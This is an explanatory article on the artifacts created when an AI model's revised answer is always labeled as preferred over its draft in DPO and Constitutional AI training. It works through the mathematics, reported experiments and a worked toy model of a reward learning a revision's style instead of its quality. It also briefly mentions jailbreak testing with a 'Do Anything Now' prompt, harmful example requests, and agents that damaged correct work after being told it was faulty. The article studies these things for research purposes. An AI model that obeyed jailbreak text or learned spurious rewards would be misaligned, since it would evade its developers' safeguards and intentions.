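# Artifacts from always labeling a model's revised answer as the preferred one

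## How a revision comes to be labeled as preferred

Developers use preference data to teach a language model which kinds of answers to give. Each item, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Originally, a person read both answers and picked the better one. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts the cost of a human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more and the cost of a model's at under a cent. Because models are so much cheaper, developers now have them do much of this work.

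One way to label a revision as preferred requires no comparison. A model writes a first answer to a prompt, the draft. It then writes a critique of what is wrong with the draft under a written rule, called a principle (a set of principles is a constitution), and rewrites the answer accordingly. The rewritten answer, the revision, goes into the data as chosen and the draft as rejected. The model that rewrites, the reviser, may be the model in training or a stronger one.

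In a revision-labeled pair, the revised answer is marked as preferred because the model wrote it second, whereas the label in a judged pair comes from a person or a model that compared the two answers. Both kinds of pair look the same when stored, and the training algorithm treats them the same way.

### How preference pairs train a model

The mathematics begins with an assumption about where labels come from. Suppose that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r^*(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two such scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

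$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

Here $d$ is the first answer's lead in quality, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Under this model a slightly better answer wins only slightly more than half of its comparisons.

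In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that estimates the hidden score. They fit it to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labeled pairs by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones. A reinforcement-learning run then adjusts the language model itself:

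$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

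Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one step can replace these two. For any reward $r$, the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for $r$ gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model alone, with no separate reward model:

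$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to compare an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\rho(y)$ acts as an implicit reward. Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer $y_w$ and pushes down that of the rejected answer $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$.

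At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half, whether or not its label is correct. Later, the weight grows for pairs that the implicit reward ranks opposite to the label. Rafailov and colleagues describe these as cases where the reward estimate is wrong, but that assumes the label is right. If the label is wrong, the larger weight strengthens the update toward the worse answer.

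### Constitutional AI: revisions first, judged pairs second

The AI company Anthropic popularized the cycle of draft, critique and revision with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

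Bai and colleagues give the example of a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. In its draft, the model recommends an app that can do this. It then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its last response is harmful, unethical or illegal, and replies that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may break the law. Next, it receives an instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and in the revision it advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble. The two instructions together make up one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them near-duplicates about harm in general, and drew one at random for each round.

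Since a revision has the same form as a draft, the cycle can run again on its own output. The team ran it four times on each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. Human writers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335. The revising model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers added worked examples of both to its context.

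They then fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained to reproduce the revisions. According to the method section, they used the revisions from all four rounds, although in the introduction they mention only the final ones. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 harmless prompts. They did not include the original harmful drafts in this training set, either as good examples or as bad ones.

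Preference pairs enter only in the second stage, and the team made them differently. The fine-tuned model produced two fresh answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model was given the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and a principle for choosing the less harmful one, again drawn at random, from another set of 16. The researchers used the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the label, so a close call got a label near 50/50. This gave 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, one per prompt. They added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it.

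In Anthropic's pairs, the preferred answer is chosen by judging the two answers against each other. The same model generated both in the same way, so the label could not be set in advance by how an answer was produced. No pair compares a draft with its own revision.

Lambert keeps the same two parts separate, with revisions serving as fine-tuning data and a model's choices between answers serving as preference data. The tutorial in NVIDIA's *Constitutional AI* does this too. It fine-tunes the open model Mistral 7B on revisions, samples new answers from the fine-tuned model, and has a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, choose between them. Using a model as a judge is also current practice outside Constitutional AI. For most of the preference data in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored several candidate answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the developers labeled the highest-scoring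 answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

### The open recipe of February 2024

The rule "revision chosen, draft rejected" appears in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a February 1, 2024 blog post by Shengyi Huang, Lewis Tunstall and their co-authors at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. They wanted a version of Anthropic's method that anyone could run.

The Hugging Face team took its prompts from the "harmless-base" part, about 42,600 training examples, of Anthropic's published preference dataset. Each prompt there comes with two answers and a crowdworker's choice between them, but the team kept only the prompts. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model with few guardrails, wrote the drafts, critiques and revisions. The principles came from Anthropic's example constitution. The team used its own worked examples, partly to keep stock openings such as "sure,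 here is a revised response" out of the revisions.

The post illustrates the process with a request about stealing an iPhone. Laid out under the column names that Hugging Face used, the record has this shape:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `init_prompt` | "How to steal an iPhone from the Apple store?" |
| `init_response` (draft) | Numbered instructions. Step 1, "Choose a target iPhone", advises settling on a model and color first, so as to blend in with other customers. |
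| `critic_prompt` | A principle that asks whether the request drew out "responses that are illegal or dangerous in any way", and how the model should have responded |
| `critic_response` (critique) | The model's assessment of its draft under that principle |
| `revision_prompt` | A request to rewrite the answer and remove whatever conflicts with the constitution |
| `revision_response` (revision) | A reply that "committing such acts goes against ethical standards and violates the law" |
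| `chosen` | The prompt with the revision |
| `rejected` | The prompt with the draft |

The last two rows repeat earlier ones and add only a ranking of the answers. The column names come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "cai-conversation-dev1705675844"*, which describes a small development version of the dataset. The card lists no column for a score, a verdict or the identity of a judge. It also lists columns for only one critique and one revision per prompt, whereas Anthropic made four of each.

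In the iPhone case, the label is right for anyone who wants a model to refuse help with theft. But Hugging Face also reports that self-critique sometimes misses responses that conflict with the principles. The rule still labels the revision as preferred in those cases, whatever the model wrote.

The team split the data in half. About 21,300 records went to fine-tuning, with the revision as the answer to imitate, and another 21,300 became DPO pairs with the revision labeled as preferred. The team introduces both datasets with the words "As suggested in the Anthropic paper". This is accurate for the fine-tuning data but loose at best for the preference data, because the paper calls for judged pairs. A reader who knows the method only through the open recipe could easily think Anthropic proposed the automatic label.

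Another group published the same construction that month, and gave it a name. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, wanted a chatbot that avoids any topic its instructions forbid. They were explicit about departing from Anthropic: Direct Principle Feedback, as they call it, skips the ranking step and runs DPO on each response and its revision. (They describe the Hugging Face work, which they cite as concurrent, as a replication of the Constitutional AI pipeline, so the difference in the pairs drops out of view there too.)

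Supporters of always labeling the revision as preferred have a serious case. The rule replaces two rounds of fine-tuning and a round of ranking with a single step of AI feedback. It also gives control over what differs within a pair. Two arbitrary samples from a model can differ in many ways, such as length, tone and facts, and the judge's verdict reflects all of these differences together. A revision starts from the draft, and the revision request can limit the change to one thing. *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese corpus of emotional-support dialogues, follows similar reasoning. Its rewriting model may improve one designated quality of a response and must preserve the rest, because an unrestricted rewrite would combine changes in tone, specificity and length into a single signal.

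Castricato and colleagues, however, filtered their revisions. Using measures of text similarity, they removed dialogues in which the draft's final turn never mentioned the forbidden topic, and dialogues in which the revision still did. Nobody compared the two answers for overall quality, so these remain revision-labeled pairs, but each had to pass a test for the property the principle requires. The Hugging Face recipe has no equivalent step.

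### What the automatic label asserts

A revision can do three different jobs in training, and each rests on a different assumption.

A revision used as a fine-tuning target only has to be worth imitating. Fine-tuning doesn't compare it with the draft, so it doesn't directly lower the draft's probability, even if the draft is better.

A developer could have a judge compare the draft and the revision as options A and B in Anthropic's multiple-choice format. The revision would then be labeled as preferred only if the judge chose it, and the judge would choose some drafts instead.

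Always labeling the revision as preferred assumes that $r^*(x,\text{revision}) > r^*(x,\text{draft})$ for every pair. The labels imply more than this inequality, because under the Bradley–Terry model a marginally better revision should win only slightly more than half the time, and the rule makes it win every time. Moving a comma in a harmless recipe is therefore labeled an improvement with the same certainty as removing instructions for theft.

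A short calculation shows what DPO aims at when origin decides the label. Write $\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the revising process produces text $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{dr}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that drafting produces it. Suppose for simplicity that a pair combines an independent draw from each. Given two texts $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the revision are

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{dr}}(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(b\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{dr}}(a\mid x)}$$

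The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the model's implicit rewards reproduce these odds, which happens when

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{dr}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The fraction measures how typical a text is of revisions rather than drafts. Quality affects it only to the extent that revisions are better than drafts, and any other consistent difference between the two affects it in the same way.

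If $\beta = 1$ and the drafts come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}$, and the trained model learns to write revisions. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives this result for chosen answers in general and concludes that their quality limits what DPO can achieve. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the difference between revisions and drafts. Castricato and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$, which they call relatively large, but even that squares the fraction, so a text twice as probable among revisions as among drafts would gain a factor of four over one equally probable in both.

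Real training does not reach the ideal endpoint the formula describes, because datasets are finite, runs stop early, and a real revision depends on its own draft. The formula is still a fair guide to the direction of training, and it shows an oddity in the Hugging Face recipe. That recipe fine-tunes on revisions first, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already leans toward the way revisions read before DPO multiplies it by the ratio of revisions to drafts.

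### Other labels that follow from origin

The revision rule is one of a family of methods that label an answer by its source. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN, 2024) prefers the human-written answer in a training set to the model's own answer to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD, 2023) has one model answer twice, first with a prompt that asks for the wanted trait and then with one that asks for its opposite, and always labels the first answer as preferred. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) is a partial case. Its annotators compared answers and could then edit the one they preferred, and the edited version ranked above both originals. That label reflects some human judgment because the editor had just read the originals, even though nobody compared the edited version with them.

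A constitution can also create a difference between chosen and rejected answers without any critique or revision. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for personas ranging from humorous to malevolent. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and a smaller student model answered the same prompts without it. The teacher's answers were labeled as chosen and the student's as rejected. The answers in each pair therefore differ in both the use of the constitution and the model that wrote them, and training favors both differences. The second difference is absent when a model revises its own drafts, but it returns when a stronger outside model revises them.

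When answers are labeled by where they came from, the harm of a wrong label is easiest to see if the answers are either true or false. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which is about updating what a model knows, starts from pairs in which the reference answer is chosen and the model's own answer is rejected. Sometimes the model's own answer is already correct, and DPO then lowers its probability, which the paper calls "the operation we must avoid". The same thing happens to a draft that needed no revision but is labeled as rejected.

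## How often the revision is really better than the draft

When a developer marks a revision as chosen, the label means that this answer is better than its draft, all things considered. The principle behind the revision usually covers much less, for instance whether the answer is sexist or whether it helps with a crime. A revision can therefore satisfy its principle and still be a worse answer. Four outcomes are possible:

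| Outcome | Example | What the automatic label rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Better overall | The revision drops instructions for theft and explains why. | The intended change |
| Equal | The revision rewords two sentences and keeps the substance. | Whatever incidental difference the rewording made |
| Better on the principle, worse overall | The revision removes a sexist joke, along with the correct dosage that the user asked for. | Following the principle at any cost |
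| Worse | The revision adds an error, or makes a harmful answer easier to use. | The opposite of the intended change |

The label is correct only when the revision is better than the draft. Most studies of revision report average improvement, which doesn't measure how often that happens. If 30 revisions in 100 are better, 60 are equal and 10 are worse, the average answer improves, but only 30% of the labels are correct.

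### A theft answer revised for misogyny

A draft and its revision can easily be equally good when the principle is chosen at random. A participant in an AI alignment course asked Mistral-7B-Instruct about stealing an iPhone from an Apple store. The draft condemned theft and then described, as a "hypothetical", how to study the cameras, distract the staff, take the phone and escape. The principle drawn for this answer was to give the strongest argument that something in it could be misogynistic.

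The model found no direct evidence of misogyny. When pressed for an argument anyway, it suggested that the word "distraction" might hint at using a woman as the distraction, but called this reading far-fetched. Its revision still explains the theft in the same order and discourages theft at the end, but it drops the condemnation at the start. The rule would label the revision as preferred, even though it is equal to the draft on misogyny and no better, perhaps slightly worse, on harm.

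The course participant also found that eight of Anthropic's 16 principles mention harm and six mention illegality. The Hugging Face recipe draws one principle at random per prompt, so an answer about theft has an even chance of getting one that doesn't mention harm. With Anthropic's four draws, the chance that none mentions harm falls to one in sixteen.

To avoid such mismatches, the participant tried choosing principles that fit each draft. The model first labeled each draft with up to three faults from a list of 13, such as "illegal" or "sexist", or with "none". It labeled about 60% of the drafts "none". The project then compared three ways of making the data, each starting from 3,000 prompts for fine-tuning on revisions and another 3,000 for DPO. The first drew every principle at random. The second matched principles to the labeled faults and discarded drafts labeled "none". The third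 also matched principles to faults, but kept the drafts labeled "none" and drew a random principle for each.

GPT-4o graded helpfulness from 1 to 10 on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers. For safety, the participant read each model's answers to ten harmful prompts, with and without a "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, a text that tells the model to ignore its rules. After both training stages the results were:

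| Training data | Helpfulness | Harm avoided, plain prompts | Harm avoided, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.62 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Random principles, all drafts | 6.01 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Matched principles, "none" drafts discarded | 5.81 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Matched principles, "none" drafts kept | 6.15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Discarding the drafts in which the model found no fault (the "none" drafts) made the trained model much easier to jailbreak. This could be because even unnecessary revisions teach something useful, or because discarding 60% of the drafts left far less data. The preference labels did not create the difference, since it was already there before DPO. After fine-tuning on revisions alone, the model trained without the "none" drafts resisted the jailbreak on 5 of 10 prompts, while the model trained with random principles resisted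 it on all 10. A "none" from a 7-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence that a draft is harmless, and the test was small, with ten prompts read by one person.

The participant's description of the DPO data labels the initial response "preferred" and the revised response "rejected", which would make the harmful draft the chosen answer. This is very probably a slip of wording, because the project followed the Hugging Face recipe, which labels the revision as preferred. Training toward the drafts should also have made the models more harmful, but the two models that kept all their drafts avoided harm on every test prompt after DPO.

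### Harmlessness rises while helpfulness falls

In a larger comparison, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic scored drafts and each of four successive revisions with 52-billion-parameter preference models trained only on human comparisons. On prompts written to provoke harmful responses, the average harmlessness score rose with every revision. The score from a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness also rose with every revision, but the score for helpfulness alone fell.

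This is an average measure of the trade-off in the third row of the table of outcomes. The developers want a less helpful answer to a request for help with hacking, and the rising combined score supports calling the revision better overall. The measurement doesn't cover harmless requests, where the same loss of helpfulness could easily outweigh a small gain in caution.

Bai and colleagues add a warning about calibration: at high values, their preference models' scores become less reliable as estimates of how often people would prefer an answer. A lead of one point between two mediocre answers may therefore mean more than the same lead between two good ones. The warning applies most to the later revisions, which have the highest scores. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later ones was less obvious.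 They also suspected that their combined preference model rewarded evasive answers, because the people who supplied its data had done so. (The revisions they read were rarely evasive.)

The scores do count against one worry raised by the iPhone example. The number of principles used made no significant difference to the average harmlessness of the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but this did not prevent more harmless revisions. A large model asked to look for sexism may well remove the crime too. But the published results are average scores, so they don't show how many individual revisions were better than their drafts.

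In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a model refined an answer, compared the result with the previous version, and continued only if it preferred the new one. The process could run for up to ten rounds but averaged 3.4. Always labeling the latest version as preferred would have continued to record improvements after the model no longer judged the revisions to be better.

Revision fails more often in small models. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran one round of critique and revision on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after disabling the models' tendency to refuse. They used 90 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Responses from the two Llama-based models were much less harmful after revision. Responses from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved less, mostly because their critiques did not identify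 the harm.

Some critiques proposed ways to improve the harmful answer, which could make the revision more dangerous than the draft. Llama 3.1 often recognized the problem but added warnings and left the harmful content in place. The automatic rule would label both kinds of revision as preferred.

### Repaired formatting and unchanged answers

Tasks with a known correct answer allow a stricter count, although they involve no constitution. An apparent improvement can still be misleading. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) noticed in *The Calibration Floor* that benchmark grading software marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer in it. A draft that runs out of space before reaching its answer therefore counts as an error. If the revision repeats the same solution and finishes, it scores higher even though the model has corrected nothing.

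Chen and colleagues split every change in accuracy into two parts. The content part comes from cases where the software could read both answers, and the format part from cases where it could read only one. They studied 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The prompt asked each model to review its reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep its answer.

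On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, revision raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by 14.5 percentage points, of which 0.7 points came from content. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.5 points, none of which came from content.

The format effect can also make revision look harmful. With prompts that often led to cut-off answers, revision seemed to lower the 4-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 6.8 points. With repaired prompts, revision seemed to raise the score by 1.0 point.

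An unreadable draft might have held a wrong answer that the revision corrected. To test this, the researchers kept the models' reasoning as written and forced each text to end in a readable answer. Where unreadable answers were common, forcing a readable one closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the content part. For the two larger Qwen models on MMLU, about five points of improvement remained, so the content part may understate real correction there.

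For preference labels, the more important finding is that revision rarely changed the answer. In 11 of 13 pairings of a larger model (4 to 12 billion parameters) with a question-answering or math task, revision changed at most 5% of the readable answers, so most of these revisions are no more correct than their drafts. This count excludes one science quiz and the coding tasks. The main exception was a trivia quiz, where revision produced a small but real gain.

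The smallest models changed their answers more often and usually for the worse. The content effect was negative in five of the six combinations with the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models. On MMLU, the smallest model changed about 20% of its readable answers and lost 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues tested only one model of each size, so they do not present this as a general effect of model size.

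A revision that repairs the draft's format, such as by finishing an answer that stopped halfway, can be better for the reader. The label is then correct, but the pair trains the model to finish its answers, which is unrelated to the principle.

Constitutional prompts probably produce more changes than these, since they tell the model to identify what is wrong and don't give it the option of keeping the answer. They also risk making a good answer worse. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) collects earlier results, including an experiment across six kinds of task in which AI agents were told that verified work was faulty and then damaged it.

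Results also vary widely between models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that revision improved accuracy for 12 of 21 models, lowered it for 7 and left it unchanged for 2. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 66.6% to 77.8%, while the much larger Devstral 2 fell from 78.1% to 40.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that label accuracy measured with one revising model holds for another.

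Whether revision helps also depends on the task. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had five language models answer questions and then reconsider their answers. On multiple-choice math, accuracy changed by less than 2% of its starting value. When the models inferred a reviewer's rating of a film from the review, every model's predictions got worse, with mean squared error rising by 5% to 29%. Human annotators improved on both tasks. The second prompt asked whether the model agreed with its earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. With more neutral wording, the film predictions still got worse, but by less. Judging whether an answer is insensitive seems closer to rating a review than to solving a math problem, so this result is a reason to doubt that constitutional revision improves answers.

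### Correcting the draft or solving the task again

When a stronger model does the revising, the revision is more often right. It may owe little to the draft, however. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated the two by testing four conditions:

1. The first model answers alone.
2. The second model revises that answer.
3. The second model answers alone, without seeing a draft.
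4. The second model "revises" an empty placeholder with the format of a draft but no relevant content.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini Flash Lite answered 61.6% correctly, and GPT-5-mini's revisions of those answers reached 79.3%. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% without a draft and 74.7% with an empty placeholder in its place. Revising the actual draft scored 4.5 points higher than revising the placeholder, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Gemini Flash improved GPT-4o-mini's drafts from 33.3% to 87.4%, but scored 89.9% without them.

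The result was different for programming problems. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1% of them alone, 83.9% when revising real drafts and 87.0% when revising an empty piece of code. Being asked to complete a program helped it, but it did slightly worse starting from a weak draft than from empty code.

Ning and colleagues also published how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred. Their counts give the outcome for each draft and its revision:

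| Task | Draft model and reviser | Wrong draft, right revision | Both right or both wrong | Right draft, wrong revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-5-mini | 51 (26%) | 131 (66%) | 16 (8%) |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash | 110 (56%) | 85 (43%) | 3 (2%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-5-mini | 71 (16%) | 343 (76%) | 37 (8%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash | 140 (31%) | 289 (64%) | 22 (5%) |
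| Programming | Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-5-mini | 368 (35%) | 669 (63%) | 17 (2%) |
| Programming | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash | 527 (50%) | 523 (50%) | 4 (0.4%) |

Average accuracy rose in every row, but the revision turned a wrong answer into a right one in at most 56% of cases. In the middle column, correctness is no reason to prefer the revision, though some revisions could still deserve the label for being clearer or better explained.

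The rule does much worse on the science questions when the roles are reversed. When GPT-4o-mini revised Gemini Flash's drafts on GPQA, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 57.6%, so at least 64 of the 198 revisions replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On programming problems, even the weaker revisers raised accuracy somewhat.

These results also weaken one argument for using revisions, which is that a revision starts from its draft and can change one thing at a time. If the reviser ignores the draft and solves the task again, the pair contrasts two separate answers, often from two different models. The label may well be correct, but the answers will also differ in ways unrelated to the principle.

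### Why more data does not average the errors out

Every preference dataset contains wrong labels, including those that people make. The usual way to model this is to assume that each label flips at random with the same probability $\epsilon$. If a careful judge would prefer answer A with probability $p$, the noisy data favor A with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\epsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

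As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, random flips shrink the preference without reversing it, so a model can still learn which answer is better with enough data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones reduced a reward model's average accuracy only from 84.3% to 75.7%.

The revision rule's errors depend on whether the prompt was harmful to begin with, whether the principle fits it, and how good the reviser is at that kind of task. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes errors in preference data generally as depending on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas most methods for handling noise assume uniform error rates.

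In a hypothetical dataset, three quarters of the prompts are harmful and one quarter harmless, and the revision is worse than the draft in 10% of the harmful cases and 70% of the harmless ones. Always preferring the revision then mislabels 25% of the pairs. If those errors were spread at random, most labels would be right for both kinds of prompt. Here most labels on harmless prompts are wrong, so collecting ten times as much data the same way strengthens the model's preference for the worse response on those prompts. Labeling the same pairs again doesn't help either, because the rule gives the same label every time, whereas a second human annotator might disagree with the first.

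A standard correction for random noise can make this worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for robust DPO, which subtracts the estimated effect of flipped labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The second term is the ordinary DPO loss with the two answers swapped. In the invented dataset, a developer who somehow knew the true average error rate would set $\epsilon = 0.25$. On harmless prompts, ordinary DPO puts 70% of its weight on the wrong order. The corrected loss raises that to $(0.75 \times 0.7 - 0.25 \times 0.3)/0.5$, or 90%, because it treats the right labels, which are the minority on these prompts, as noise.

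In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's human preference data, either at random or to favor shorter answers. They then trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with several methods and measured how accurately each ranked test pairs. When at least 20% of labels were flipped by length, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO that models label noise, ranked pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. It did better in a separate test on Mistral 7B with 20% random flips. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 27.4%, against 25.1% for SimPO, which has no noise correction. Dr. DPO's failure on length-based flips may not carry over to revision-labeled pairs, because the test used judged pairs with deliberately altered labels. But it fits the calculation above, in which a correction meant for random errors does worse than none.

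Pairs in which the draft and revision are equally good also push training in one direction, even though neither answer is the wrong choice. A judge with no reason to prefer either answer would choose the revision about half the time, so the updates would roughly cancel over many pairs. When the revision is always labeled as preferred, the updates add up, and training rewards any small but consistent difference between revisions and drafts.

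## What a model learns from the style of revisions

When the revision is always labeled as preferred, any feature that revisions have and drafts lack predicts the label perfectly, whether or not it improves the answer. Quality predicts the label only when the revision is better than the draft.

### A reward with two features

Suppose a reward model scores an answer on its style $s$, meaning how much it reads like a revision, and its quality $q$:

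$$r = a\,s + b\,q$$

Training adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$. In every pair, the revision has one point more style than the draft. It has one point more quality in 70% of pairs and one point less in the other 30%. Since the revision is always the chosen answer, the logistic loss is

$$L(a,b) = -0.7\log\sigma(a+b) - 0.3\log\sigma(a-b)$$

The slope of this loss in $a$ is $-0.7\,\sigma(-a-b) - 0.3\,\sigma(b-a)$, which is negative everywhere. More weight on style always lowers the loss, so no value of $a$ minimizes it, and $a$ keeps growing throughout training.

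The slope in $b$ is zero when $0.7\,\sigma(-a-b) = 0.3\,\sigma(b-a)$. When $a$ is large, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $e^{-z}$, and a common factor of $e^{-a}$ cancels to leave $0.7e^{-b} = 0.3e^{b}$, so $b = \tfrac12\ln(7/3) \approx 0.42$. If drafts and revisions had the same style, $a$ would drop out of the loss and the condition would be $0.7\,\sigma(-b) = 0.3\,\sigma(b)$, which gives $b = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$.

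The style difference therefore halves the weight on quality but doesn't remove it. Between two answers in the same style, the model prefers the better one with probability 60% instead of 70%. Training that starts from zero passes through roughly $a = 3$, $b = 0.44$, where the model prefers a worse answer written like a revision to a better one written like a draft with probability 93%. The ordering is wrong from the first step, because the two slopes at $a = b = 0$ are $-0.5$ and $-0.2$, so that step moves the style weight 2.5 times as far as the quality weight.

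A developer can't tell from the loss curve that the model has learned to rely on style. When originals and revisions don't differ in style, the loss can't fall below 0.61, because 30% of the labels contradict quality. A style difference lets the loss fall to zero, which a developer may mistake for success.

More accurate labels would not solve the problem by themselves. If quality also rose by one point in every pair, the labels would fit a reward for style, a reward for quality or any mixture equally well. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The chosen answer was always the correct letter and the rejected one a random wrong letter, so every label was right. But each prompt also contained a cue that reliably marked the correct letter. On 300 test questions where the cue marked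 a wrong letter instead, the model gave that letter the highest score 81% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$ and 62% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. (At $\beta = 0.5$ the measurement returned a constant result, so it is uninformative.) The parallel is not exact, because the cue was in the prompt, while the style of a revision is in the answer itself.

### From the toy to DPO

Because DPO's implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, one extra point of reward for style multiplies the odds of a revision-styled answer over a draft-styled one by $e^{1/\beta}$, compared with the reference model. That is a factor of about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Small shifts in word choice can add up to a factor of 22,000 because it applies to the whole answer. Spread over 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), it comes to about 5% per token.

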